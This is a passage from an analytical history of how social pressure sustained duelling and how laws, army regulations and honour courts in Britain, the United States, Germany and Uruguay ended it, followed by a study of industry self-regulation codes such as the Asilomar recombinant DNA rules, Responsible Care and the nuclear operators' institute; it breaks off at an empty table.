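Officers in a regiment may all fight duels even if each of them privately thinks duelling is a sin. If slightly more than 45 per cent refused at the same time, the others would be better off refusing too, but nobody wants to go first because his own side would punish him. This differs from the repeated dilemma described earlier, in which each party is tempted to cheat while the others hold back, because an officer who expects the others to refuse is happy to refuse too.

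Real duellists described much the same pressure. When William Adam took offence at a speech by the politician Charles James Fox, he at first accepted Fox's explanation, but he later said his friends were not satisfied, and the two men fought. Two attorneys who were friends quarrelled while drinking and duelled, even though everyone thought the cause trivial. The *Gentleman's Magazine* blamed "an absurd unwarrantable fear of what might be said and thought".

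Some men safely refused to duel. *The Times* printed a letter congratulating Lord George Cavendish for going to court against a man who had insulted him. A lord with a secure fortune probably had less to lose than a junior officer whose career depended on his colleagues' opinion.

### Fewer deaths in each duel

A safer duel was also harder to refuse. If the officer in the example had faced a sword, with a 22 per cent risk of death, fighting would have left him 210 worse off, even after counting his comrades' esteem. He would have refused even if no one else did. The figures are invented, and the shame of refusing may have been greater when gentlemen used swords, but a lower risk weakens a man's reasons for refusing. Shoemaker suggests that the milder rules may have helped duelling survive despite widespread criticism.

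If the risk to each man fell by two-thirds, total deaths would also have fallen unless the number of duels at least tripled. Corfield's figures show an average of fewer than 1.5 recorded duels a year in London from 1660 to 1830, but about three times as many, 4.5 a year, between 1776 and 1800. Some of this increase must come from better records, since newspapers multiplied and reported more nonfatal duels. The evidence therefore cannot show whether the code reduced total deaths in London.

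Defenders of duelling said that street fights were worse. Barnwell Rhett, in the preface to an 1878 edition of a Southern duelling manual, claimed that they were fifty times as deadly as duels. *Honorable Hotbloods*, an article in Humanities (2008), describes a fight like these. In January 1900 two officers with an old quarrel met in a hotel lobby in Frankfort, Kentucky, and started shooting at once. One of them died, along with four bystanders. A duel with seconds in an empty field would at least have spared the bystanders.

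But some of the men who duelled might otherwise have written to a newspaper, gone to court or done nothing. In the newspaper reports that Ahn and colleagues collected, 40 per cent of affairs of honour in the North ended peacefully, compared with 11 per cent in the South, where the code had far more support. Newspapers preferred violent stories, and the sample is small. Still, if the code had mainly reconciled people, the South should have had the larger share of peaceful endings.

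## How duelling was ended, 1800 to 1992

Under English law, killing an opponent in a duel was murder, punishable by death, even if both sides had followed the duelling code. Any second who had helped the killer was also guilty of murder. French kings had also made duelling a capital crime but pardoned most offenders, though Louis XIII had the count of Bouteville beheaded in 1627 for a duel in a Paris square. North Carolina introduced the death penalty in 1802, and according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia every Southern state eventually passed some law against duelling.

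Gentlemen kept duelling in all these places for decades. They largely stopped in Britain around 1850, in the American South after the Civil War of 1861–1865, and in Germany with the First World War. In Uruguay, where duelling became legal in 1920, they were still fighting duels in the 1970s.

### Why the death penalty failed

In March 1844 Turner, the member of Parliament for Truro, told the House of Commons that 172 duels had taken place under George III, who reigned from 1760 to 1820. He counted 91 deaths and two executions of duellists, according to Hansard, the report of parliamentary debates. His list probably left out many harmless duels, because 91 deaths among 344 duellists is a death rate of 26 per cent, while Shoemaker found a rate of 7 per cent for London pistol duels. Including the harmless duels would not change the ratio of two executions to 91 deaths.

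Turner blamed the severity of the law, arguing that jurors acquitted duellists because they thought killing a man in a fair fight was wrong but did not deserve hanging. Parliament had recently replaced the death penalty for forgery with a milder punishment, and he expected juries to convict if it did the same for duelling. Viscount Howick, a former Secretary at War (the minister responsible for army finances), had made the same argument a few days earlier. According to Hansard, he also wanted the courts to offer proper redress for insults, so that insulted men would have an alternative to duelling.

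Sympathy for duellists also protected them. In 1841 the House of Lords tried one of its own members, Lord Cardigan, for shooting a Captain Tuckett. According to the historian Oman, the peers acquitted him because the charge named a Harvey Tuckett, while the prosecution had proved only that he shot a James Garnett Harvey Tuckett. Oman calls this an obvious conspiracy to defeat justice. The Regimental Rogue's *Duelling in the Army* notes that magistrates came from the same class as army officers and shared their code of honour. Officers also hid their duels from the authorities.

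The army had its own ban in the Articles of War, its disciplinary code, which allowed a court-martial to cashier an officer (dismiss him in disgrace) for sending or carrying a challenge. Captain Bernal, an officer and MP, called this rule a dead letter in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Supply Duelling*. He said he knew of no ordinary case in which the army had tried anyone for carrying a challenge. He also admitted that he had once helped drive an officer out of his regiment for refusing to fight a duel.

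Politicians disagreed about whether the army punished men who refused to duel. Howick told the Commons that the army had in practice forced officers to fight in some circumstances. Sir Henry Hardinge, the Secretary at War in 1844, replied that in forty years he had never known a court-martial to punish a man for declining a challenge. He thought the officers tried for putting up with insults had behaved disgracefully and were afraid to ask for an inquiry. He also knew of a field officer who had refused to fight on religious grounds and kept his commission, because the Commander-in-Chief had investigated and cleared him. In a later debate Bernal cited a lieutenant-colonel of Marines who was court-martialled in 1818 for "neglecting to demand the honourable adjustment of a quarrel". He said that more recently an ensign in Bombay had lost his rank and pay for six months after taking a blow without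 seeking redress.

Hardinge was probably right that no court openly convicted a man of not duelling. But by his own account, a court cashiered an officer in 1843 for putting up with being called a liar and a scoundrel. A junior officer who read that charge had to guess what redress the court expected. Even if he guessed correctly, his colleagues could still refuse to speak to him, which one member of the Commons thought "a great deal worse than being cashiered".

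### The death of Colonel Fawcett

On 1 July 1843 Lieutenant Alexander Munro of the Royal Horse Guards shot his brother-in-law, Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel near Camden Town in London. The Spectator reported that they had argued at Fawcett's house about family property. Fawcett, who had recently served with distinction in China, died of the wound, and Munro fled abroad.

Munro later defended himself in a letter to Thomas Duncombe, a member of Parliament, who read it to the Commons. Munro wrote that on the day between the quarrel and the duel, he had asked an officer of thirty years' standing what to do, and the officer told him he must get an apology or fight. A general said that nobody holding the Queen's commission could live under such an insult. Three more friends with army experience agreed. Munro then signed a statement that he was fighting against his will, and at the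 duel he asked his second three times whether anything could stop it.

He was avoiding a murder trial, so he had good reason to exaggerate this pressure. His wife also disputed part of the story, denying in a letter printed in Hansard's *The Camden Town Duel* that his brother officers had advised him. Still, Duncombe, a critic of duelling, told the Commons that hardly a man listening would have acted differently after the same insult.

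The Association for the Suppression of Duelling first met a month later, on 4 August, at a hotel near Charing Cross. The Spectator reported that Lord Lifford took the chair and that the members asked the Queen to express her disapproval of duelling. Turner put the membership at 349 men, including 13 admirals, 67 field officers, 68 army and navy captains, 17 naval lieutenants, 31 noblemen and 16 members of Parliament. Nearly half were officers, and only one was a clergyman of the Church of England. Turner's full list of categories adds up to 354, so he may have counted a few men twice.

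Their rank mattered because it was difficult to call an admiral who had fought in battle a coward. William Cowper, a member of the association who sat in the Commons, argued that those who joined had virtually pledged not to fight, and announced that he would refuse a challenge. Sir Robert Inglis replied that saying so took much more courage than accepting a challenge. But the pledge could protect a member only if other people knew about it. Turner had asked twenty members of Parliament about the association, and none of them had heard of it.

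The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, did not want a new law. On 27 February 1844, according to Hansard, he said that the existing law was adequate and that civilisation was already reducing the number of duels. He preferred to use the government's authority over its own officers. The army had removed Munro from his post, and the War Office had refused Fawcett's widow her pension.

The War Office's refusal to give Mrs Fawcett a pension caused more argument than anything else in the affair. She had already lost £3,200, the sum her husband could have received by selling his commission a week before he died. Hardinge explained that the War Office judged each duel on its circumstances. It had refused a pension after a fatal duel in Ceylon, but granted one to the widow of a Captain Boyd, whose opponent had forced him to fight. Hardinge thought Fawcett had no such excuse, because the insult was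 trivial and he and his opponent were related by marriage.

Howick saw that this reasoning could encourage duelling. Refusing a pension because one duel was unjustified implied that other duels were justified and that the widows of men killed in them would be paid. Sir Charles Napier added that the government had never published its policy, so Fawcett may not have known that he was risking his wife's income. The Spectator's *A Law Impossible to Obey* complained that ministers had punished Munro and Fawcett's widow without even pretending to abolish duelling.

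The men now trying to discourage duels had also been involved in one themselves. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged Lord Winchilsea to a duel over a political insult, and Hardinge delivered the letter containing the challenge. By 1844 Wellington commanded the army.

### How the 1844 Articles changed an officer's choice

Hardinge announced the new Articles of War in March 1844. They allowed a court-martial to cashier an officer who challenged another officer to a duel or accepted such a challenge. The same penalty applied to anyone who knew of a planned duel and did not try to prevent it, who reproached a man for refusing a challenge, or who rejected a reasonable offer of settlement. Seconds who had tried hard to reconcile the two sides could expect a lighter punishment. The Queen also declared her approval of officers who apologised or accepted an apology. If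 that failed, they were to take the quarrel to their commanding officer. Under the Articles, those who then refused to fight would be regarded as having behaved honourably.

Critics thought the reform was weak. Duncombe, Howick and Lord Palmerston pointed out that it was in some respects milder than the existing rule. It did not apply to officers on half-pay, who were not on active service, or to quarrels with civilians. Hardinge said that an officer insulted in the street should be as free as anyone else to defend his honour. The promise that refusing a challenge carried no disgrace had already appeared in an older Article, which Hardinge himself had read out, and officers had kept duelling despite it.

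The commanding officer's role was more useful. An insulted man could now refer the matter to him and say that he was obeying the Queen, whereas before, a man who declined to fight could only wait to be called a coward. The officer in the earlier example loses 60 by fighting, after allowing for his comrades' esteem, and 200 by refusing alone. If his career is worth 300 to him and q is the chance that the army will dismiss him for duelling, his expected loss from fighting rises to 60 + 300q. He will refuse if this is more than his loss from refusing.

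| What refusing costs him (invented figures) | Chance of dismissal needed to stop him |
|---|---|
| 200, because his colleagues shun him as before | More than 47% |
| 100, because the new procedure halves the shame | More than 13% |
| Less than 60 | None |

If this officer's colleagues still despise him for refusing a duel, an army that rarely convicts duellists will not stop him from fighting. If the new procedure gives him a respectable way to decline, a modest risk of dismissal is enough. The Articles therefore combined two measures that would each have been weak alone. Denying his widow a pension does much less to deter him. With a 7 per cent risk of death, losing a pension worth 300 to him adds only 21 to his expected loss from fighting.

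The navy adopted the same principle, but the authorities rejected Prince Albert's proposal for a court of honour to hear officers' grievances, according to History Answers' *England's Last Duel*. In 1845 Henry Hawkey, a lieutenant of Marines, killed James Seton, a former cavalry officer, near Portsmouth in the last fatal duel in England between two Englishmen. By 1861, newspaper readers believed nobody had fought a duel in the country for almost a decade.

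Officers' attitudes to duelling changed more slowly than their conduct. An item on Dickens Journals Online shows that in 1854 the authorities were reprinting statements from 1844 to correct an "erroneous notion" about officers and duelling. *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (Masterson, 2017) describes the 1862 court-martial of a Captain Robertson, whose colonel had allegedly tried to bully him out of the regiment for not having fought a duel. Some senior officers evidently still thought a gentleman should fight, even though the Articles had stated in 1844 that he did not have to.

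### Bans on holding office in the United States

In February 1838 Congressman William Graves of Kentucky killed Congressman Jonathan Cilley of Maine in a duel outside Washington. The newspaper editor James Watson Webb had challenged Cilley, who refused to deal with him. According to the history site Bunk, Graves delivered Webb's challenge, took offence at Cilley's manner and then challenged Cilley himself. They fought with rifles at eighty paces. Both missed twice, and Cilley was ready to stop, but Graves insisted on a third exchange and shot him dead.

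Refusing to duel would have done Cilley little harm at home because, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Duel* reports, New Englanders attached no stigma to it. But in Washington he had to work with Southern politicians who did, and the opinion of the men around him apparently mattered more.

On 20 February 1839, after petitions from across the country, Congress banned giving or accepting challenges to duel in the District of Columbia. findingDulcinea (2012) quotes Jennie Meade of George Washington University, who found that the act satisfied the public but did not work, and that duellists kept meeting, mostly in darkness, at the Bladensburg duelling ground just over the border in Maryland.

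Many states tried to deter ambitious men from duelling by barring duellists from public office. Tennessee did this in its constitution of 1835. Louisiana also took away their vote and made voters swear that they had not duelled, an oath that the state's supreme court upheld in *Dwight v. Rice* in 1850. North Carolina's constitution of 1868, quoted in Balkinization's *Dueling Disqualifications* (2023), barred anyone who fought, acted as a second, carried a challenge or agreed to leave the state for a duel. The last provision was evidently aimed at people who evaded such laws by duelling in another state. Disqualification from office was a fitting penalty because American duellists, as Meade points out, were mostly lawyers, officeholders and other gentlemen.

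The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1995 that barring duellists from public office had an advantage over an ordinary criminal law (reprinted in Madisonian's *Is Dueling the Answer?*, 2008). A gentleman who declined a challenge because duelling was illegal would look afraid, since his challenger could say that commoners had made the law. Breaking it might even prove his loyalty to his class. But gentlemen also believed they had a duty to serve the state. If duelling would bar him from office, a gentleman could say that he would gladly fight but had to remain eligible to serve, and other gentlemen had to respect that excuse.

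Francis Bacon had made a similar argument more than two centuries earlier, in a passage that Turner read to the Commons. Bacon argued that duelling rested on a false idea of honour and that the king should punish duellists by taking their honour away, banishing them from his presence. Napier suggested barring duellists from ministerial office in Britain, but admitted that this would have deprived the country of Wellington as a minister.

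The historian Harwell Wells tested the argument against the record of the Southern states and found that the anti-duelling laws had failed, according to the abstract of his article (Legal History Blog, *Two from Wells on Anti-Duelling*, 2008). Wells agrees that legislators carefully designed the laws to undermine the customs that supported duelling. But the people responsible for enforcing the laws lived by the same customs and did not enforce them. In his view, the Civil War ended duelling in the South.

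Lessig had conceded much of this. He wrote that attempts to regulate duelling were mostly ineffective, and that legislatures kept exempting everyone who had already duelled, so gentlemen could expect another exemption. His claim was about how a ban on office could work, so Wells's evidence counts mainly against writers who treat the Southern laws as a success. But it also exposes a gap in the mechanism. The excuse works only if the challenger believes that a duel would end a political career. Ahn and colleagues identified 56 senators who took part in at least one affair of honour, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated duelling. A man could hardly claim that he had to refuse to protect his career when so many duellists sat in the Senate.

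Kentucky's oath has a similar weakness. Since the mid-nineteenth century, the state's officials have had to swear that they have not fought a duel, sent or accepted a challenge, or acted as a second. Officials and lawyers still take the oath today, but it covers only conduct since the present constitution was adopted. When Kentucky adopted a new constitution in 1891, people who had duelled only before then could truthfully take the oath.

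Informal pressure may have worked better than these laws in some places. In a student thesis on Savannah, Georgia, Feith (2016) argues that opponents of duelling reduced it there before the Civil War by intervening personally in quarrels and working within the gentlemen's own ideas of honour, and that they only occasionally asked the authorities for help. If Feith is right, Wells's conclusion about laws does not extend to every kind of reform, though we cannot generalise from one city to the whole South.

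The war's effect is hard to separate from what followed it. Wells, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Dueling* (2024), thought that duelling held little attraction for returning soldiers. But the war also ruined many planters and abolished slavery, so fewer men depended on personal loans secured by a planter's good name. Kingston and Wright's credit theory would therefore predict the same decline. Conventions held under Reconstruction also wrote the constitutions of 1868. The old elite had lost much of its power for a few years, so the people in charge of enforcing the bans were less likely to be duellists or their friends.

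### Honour courts in Germany and Uruguay

German officers were less free to refuse a duel than Munro was. In an order of 1874, Emperor Wilhelm I said he would tolerate neither an officer who wantonly injured a comrade's honour nor one who did not know how to defend his own. Catholic officers who said their faith forbade duelling could lose their commissions. Duelling was a crime, but the courts sentenced offenders to fortress detention, which was comfortable and carried no disgrace, and the monarch often pardoned them early.

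In 1896 a lieutenant named Brüsewitz killed an unarmed workman in a Karlsruhe café because he felt insulted. Public anger at the officers' idea of honour grew, and on 1 January 1897 Wilhelm II ordered officers to report their quarrels to a regimental council of honour. The council investigated and tried to arrange a settlement before anyone could fight.

Wilhelm II's order resembled the British reform in letting an officer hand his quarrel to a superior body without looking timid. But Britain had also declared that an officer who then refused to fight had done his duty. Wilhelm left the duel available for insults that the council could not settle, and an officer who refused to fight over one could still be dismissed. The order could prevent bloodshed over trifles while making the remaining duels look more legitimate, since senior officers had examined the quarrel and found no other solution.

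Aristocrats led the opposition to duelling. Alfonso de Borbón, a Spanish prince living in Austria, promoted anti-duelling leagues from about 1900, and Prince Karl zu Löwenstein headed a German league founded in 1902. They wanted courts of honour and stronger laws against insult, so that gentlemen could defend their reputations another way. Like the admirals in London, the princes could oppose it without being taken for cowards. But they could not protect a lieutenant whose commanding officer expected him to fight, and duels continued until 1914.

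Uruguay legalised duelling in 1920. Politicians and journalists had long ignored the ban, and prosecutors had done little to enforce it. On 2 April that year the former president José Batlle y Ordóñez killed Washington Beltrán, a politician and newspaper editor, in a pistol duel. In August the legislature exempted duellists from punishment if a tribunal of honour had first ruled that the insult justified a fight. Because the tribunal could refuse, the law gave an offended man a respectable way to back down, but it also officially approved the duels that went ahead.

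Lord John Manners predicted in the British debates of 1844 that any court of honour would fail and that only popular feeling could end duelling. The Uruguayan law lasted 72 years. Two retired generals fought a duel as late as 1971, but duelling had already fallen out of use by the time the legislature repealed the law in 1992, so repeal cannot explain why the duels stopped.

### Which explanation fits

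The countries differed in ways that help to separate the possible causes.

| Place | When duels largely stopped | Position of employers or the state | Role of the middle class | Destructive war just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Around 1850 | Army offered an alternative from 1844 | Mostly critics | No |
| Northern United States | Before the Civil War | Laws in many states | Mostly critics | No |
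| Southern United States | After 1865 | Bans on office, rarely enforced | Divided | Yes |
| Germany | During the First World War | Army expected officers to defend their honour | Many took part | Yes |
| Uruguay | By the 1970s | Legal after a tribunal's ruling | Politicians and journalists took part | No |

Whether a growing middle class discourages duelling depends on whether its members want to replace the elite's code or be accepted under it. The historian Donna Andrew credited the end of English duelling to a commercially minded middle class that rejected the aristocratic code and defined a gentleman in its own way, and British newspapers did mock duellists. In Germany and France, the middle class adopted the duel, partly because it let a lawyer or a reserve officer claim equality with a nobleman.

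The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Honor Code* (2010), argues that honour played a larger part. Gentlemen had duelled for centuries even though people knew it was illegal, unchristian and a poor way to find out who was right. In Appiah's account, they stopped when duelling began to make them look ridiculous instead of winning them respect. He treats Wellington's duel of 1829, which the press mocked, as a sign of this change. He also thinks duelling lost its value as a mark of rank once men of lower standing took it up.

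Appiah's account fits the praise Cowper received for saying he would refuse a challenge, and it explains why old arguments suddenly began to persuade people. But ridicule may have been as much a result of the decline as a cause, because people laugh more freely at a custom their friends have given up. Robertson's treatment in 1862 also shows that opinion within the army had not simply reversed. Germany is harder to explain this way, since duelling spread there to students and professional men without losing its prestige. Perhaps it was still exclusive enough, because workers and shopkeepers could not take part.

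An explanation based on elite self-interest can look much like Appiah's. Masterson cites a nineteenth-century claim that British aristocrats abandoned the duel to "ridicule and shopboys" because it had started to help outsiders rise. In Allen and Reed's theory, duelling helped patrons choose trustworthy men, so the elite would lose little by dropping it once shopboys could pass the test. But if that was mainly what duelling did, it should have lasted about as long as patronage. British gentlemen stopped duelling about twenty years before the civil service introduced open competitive examinations for most posts in 1870 and the army stopped selling commissions in 1871.

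The comparison between Britain and Germany is the best evidence that employers mattered. Both countries had aristocratic officers, Christian critics of duelling and laws against it. The British army told its officers in 1844 that they could honourably refuse a challenge, and duels ended within about a decade. The German army kept punishing officers who refused, and its officers duelled for another seventy years.

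The timing within Britain is less clear. Hardinge told the Commons that officers at Chatham had not fought a duel for eight years, and that the Royal Artillery at Woolwich had apparently gone twenty years without one. He believed there had once been fifty duels for every one in his own time. Turner disagreed and counted four duels a year in 1838 and 1839, compared with an average of fewer than three a year under George III. Newspapers reported duels more fully by the 1830s, so his figures do not prove an increase. If Hardinge was right, the Articles hastened a decline already under way. Civilians also gave up duelling although the Articles did not apply to them, which suggests either that they copied the officers, as Hardinge had hoped, or that something else influenced both.

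The wars that ended duelling also destroyed the institutions that had enforced it. Southern planters lost the enslaved labour on which their wealth and position rested, and in 1918 the German officer corps lost the emperor whose orders had required its members to defend their honour. War alone explains little, since duelling continued during and after other wars. Hardinge recalled that four or five duels could take place in a single day when the British army was on the Continent, and duelling flourished in France after its defeat by Prussia in 1870–1871. A French gentleman in 1871 still had newspapers, a parliament and colleagues who expected him to answer an insult, so he had much the same reasons to duel as before the war.

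## Industries that wrote their own rules, 1974 to the 2010s

Between 1974 and 1989, molecular biologists, nuclear power companies and chemical manufacturers in the United States wrote codes for themselves. Gentlemen had written their duelling codes in defiance of the law, but these three groups all eventually used theirs to argue that they did not need stricter laws. The members of each group also shared a reputation, so one careless laboratory or plant could bring public anger and regulation on all the others.

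### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists continued with other recombinant DNA work.

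No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the work and the pause lasted only about eight months. Scientists also had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret, since an experiment brings them little benefit until they publish it, and publishing would have revealed the violation.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and rooms that kept air from flowing out, or biological, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists advised against a few experiments altogether.

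In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded much of American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines that anyone taking its money had to follow. It also required universities to set up committees to review the work. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division. Private companies did not depend on NIH money, so the guidelines did not bind them, though many said they would comply.

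Berg and his colleagues asked for the pause before anyone had been hurt and before Congress had shown much interest, and it delayed their own research. Conscience therefore explains the beginning of the code better than a wish to pre-empt regulation does. Self-interest became more important later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of Harvard's recombinant work for several months, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research. Many biologists lobbied against them, arguing that the NIH guidelines were enough. Congress passed none of the bills, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as new evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

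Most of the people who wrote the rules at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments themselves. They concentrated on accidents and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

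The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989. The association's members, about 180 companies that together produced most of the industry's output, had to accept the code to remain members. The code consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as waste, accidents and emergency plans. Companies had to follow these practices but did not have to achieve particular results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

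Chief executives signed yearly assessments of their own companies' progress, and at first no outsider checked them. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

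Campaigners tested one of the programme's promises, that members would make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about these policies (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, which is about one in ten of the plants called. When the group repeated the test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

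Defenders of the members said they acted out of conviction. *Voluntary Codes*, a book about private rule-making, quotes a description of the programme in Canada as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking". But a company without that attitude could also join, and it had a good reason to. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, cleaning up costs a firm 4, and each clean-up improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 1 to every firm. If all ten clean up, each gains 10 and pays 4. But whatever the others do, a firm that cleans up pays 4 and gets only 1 back from its own effort, so it does better to sign the code and not clean up.

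If a very large firm's name is so closely tied to the industry that each clean-up is worth 5 to it, the firm will clean up even if nobody else does. King and Lenox suggest that DuPont was in roughly this position. Firms outside the association could also free ride. Jennifer Nash observes that they enjoyed many of the benefits of its work.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that American factories must report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and compared that with its actual emissions.

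Large and well-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, and so were firms that polluted more than similar firms. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not improved its members' performance. They did not claim that it had made members worse, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so judging the programme by its members' progress alone would be misleading.

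If firms join Responsible Care because they find pollution hard to reduce, they will look bad in a comparison with non-members even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the article, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not directly cause it to cut pollution at its plants in Louisiana. If pollution at plants like those in Louisiana changes after their owners join, the programme is more likely to be the cause.

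By this method, membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The estimate assumes that what a firm learns at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another, such as when Dow has plants in both New Jersey and Louisiana. This may not always hold. But if lessons did spread within firms, one would expect members' other plants to get cleaner, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found the opposite.

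King and Lenox suggest that joining a clean-up programme could make a plant dirtier because membership works like insurance. A member that has an accident or faces a lawsuit can say that it followed accepted practice, and campaigners who cannot tell good members from bad ones may look for targets elsewhere. A chemical firm could easily get this protection whatever the state of its plants, unlike the factory owner in the signalling example who invites inspectors.

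### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. The estimated reduction was 85.9 per cent for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of the code.

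These figures need some caution. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* count accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and they show that members had more of these than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The large benefit comes from comparing members' rate with an estimate of what it would have been outside the programme, 4.31. For that estimate to be right, members' plants would have to be nearly four times as dangerous as other firms' plants without the programme. The result only just passes the loosest of the usual statistical tests, and the effect on fatal accidents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, the benefit fell by more than three-quarters, to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

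Even the smaller figure shows the opposite effect from the pollution results. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to how much each improvement benefited the company. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and raises its insurance costs, and workers have good reason to help prevent one. Managers can do a lot to prevent accidents simply by paying attention, and chief executives who fell behind on the code had to face their counterparts from leading firms at quarterly regional meetings. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them.

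The codes called for improvements for people downwind and for members' own plants and staff in much the same language. Members acting out of conviction should have done something for both, but they apparently kept only the part of the promise that saved them money.

### Outside auditors

In 1996 the association began having other companies review its members' management, but these reviews were not audits and did not look for violations of the law. In 2002 it decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

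Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gave several reasons for the change in 2006. Outsiders gave Responsible Care little recognition and were calling for independent oversight. Regulation had also expanded, so that by 2002 only 25 per cent of the programme went beyond what the law required, down from 87 per cent in 1988.

King had argued for outside checks, and in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he says effective programmes have clear and impartial evaluation. But outside auditors seem to have changed little at Responsible Care. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary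 self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a company with an excellent system for setting waste targets could be certified even if the targets were low. For accidents, Li and colleagues (2014) raise another possibility, that certification may have had little left to improve. They found that between 1995 and 2010 the programme as a whole no longer reduced members' accidents compared with those of other firms. Either it had helped mainly in its early years, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

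The association itself reports that its members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has again reached a record low (*Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record low employee safety*, BIC Magazine). The members may well be safer than before, but their rate alone cannot show whether the programme is responsible, because firms outside it may have improved just as much.

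### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards, and by the end of the year nuclear plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at the worst-run plant could have shut down all the rest.

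The institute sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff borrowed from other companies. They spend about two weeks watching people work and reviewing records. The institute then grades the plant and reports to the company's chief executive. It keeps the reports from the public, which encourages employees to speak frankly but leaves neighbours unable to judge how safe the plant is.

Chief executives also learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare with the others. One whose plant has earned a poor grade has to sit among colleagues who know about it and know that the plant puts their own companies at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs the company money.

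The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that the institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered it to shut down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute's peer pressure depended on the regulator. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and closed the plant, which stopped it from earning money. The institute then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the president and chairman both left in 1988.

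Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept this and name several advantages it had over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, so they could watch each other more easily. Regulation also limited competition between them, so a company could spend more on safety without fear of losing customers to a cheaper rival.

The institute's own effect is hard to measure, however. Every American operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same problem for codes in other concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so either the institute or the stricter rules could have made the plants safer.

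| Code | What members feared | Who checked | What happened to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
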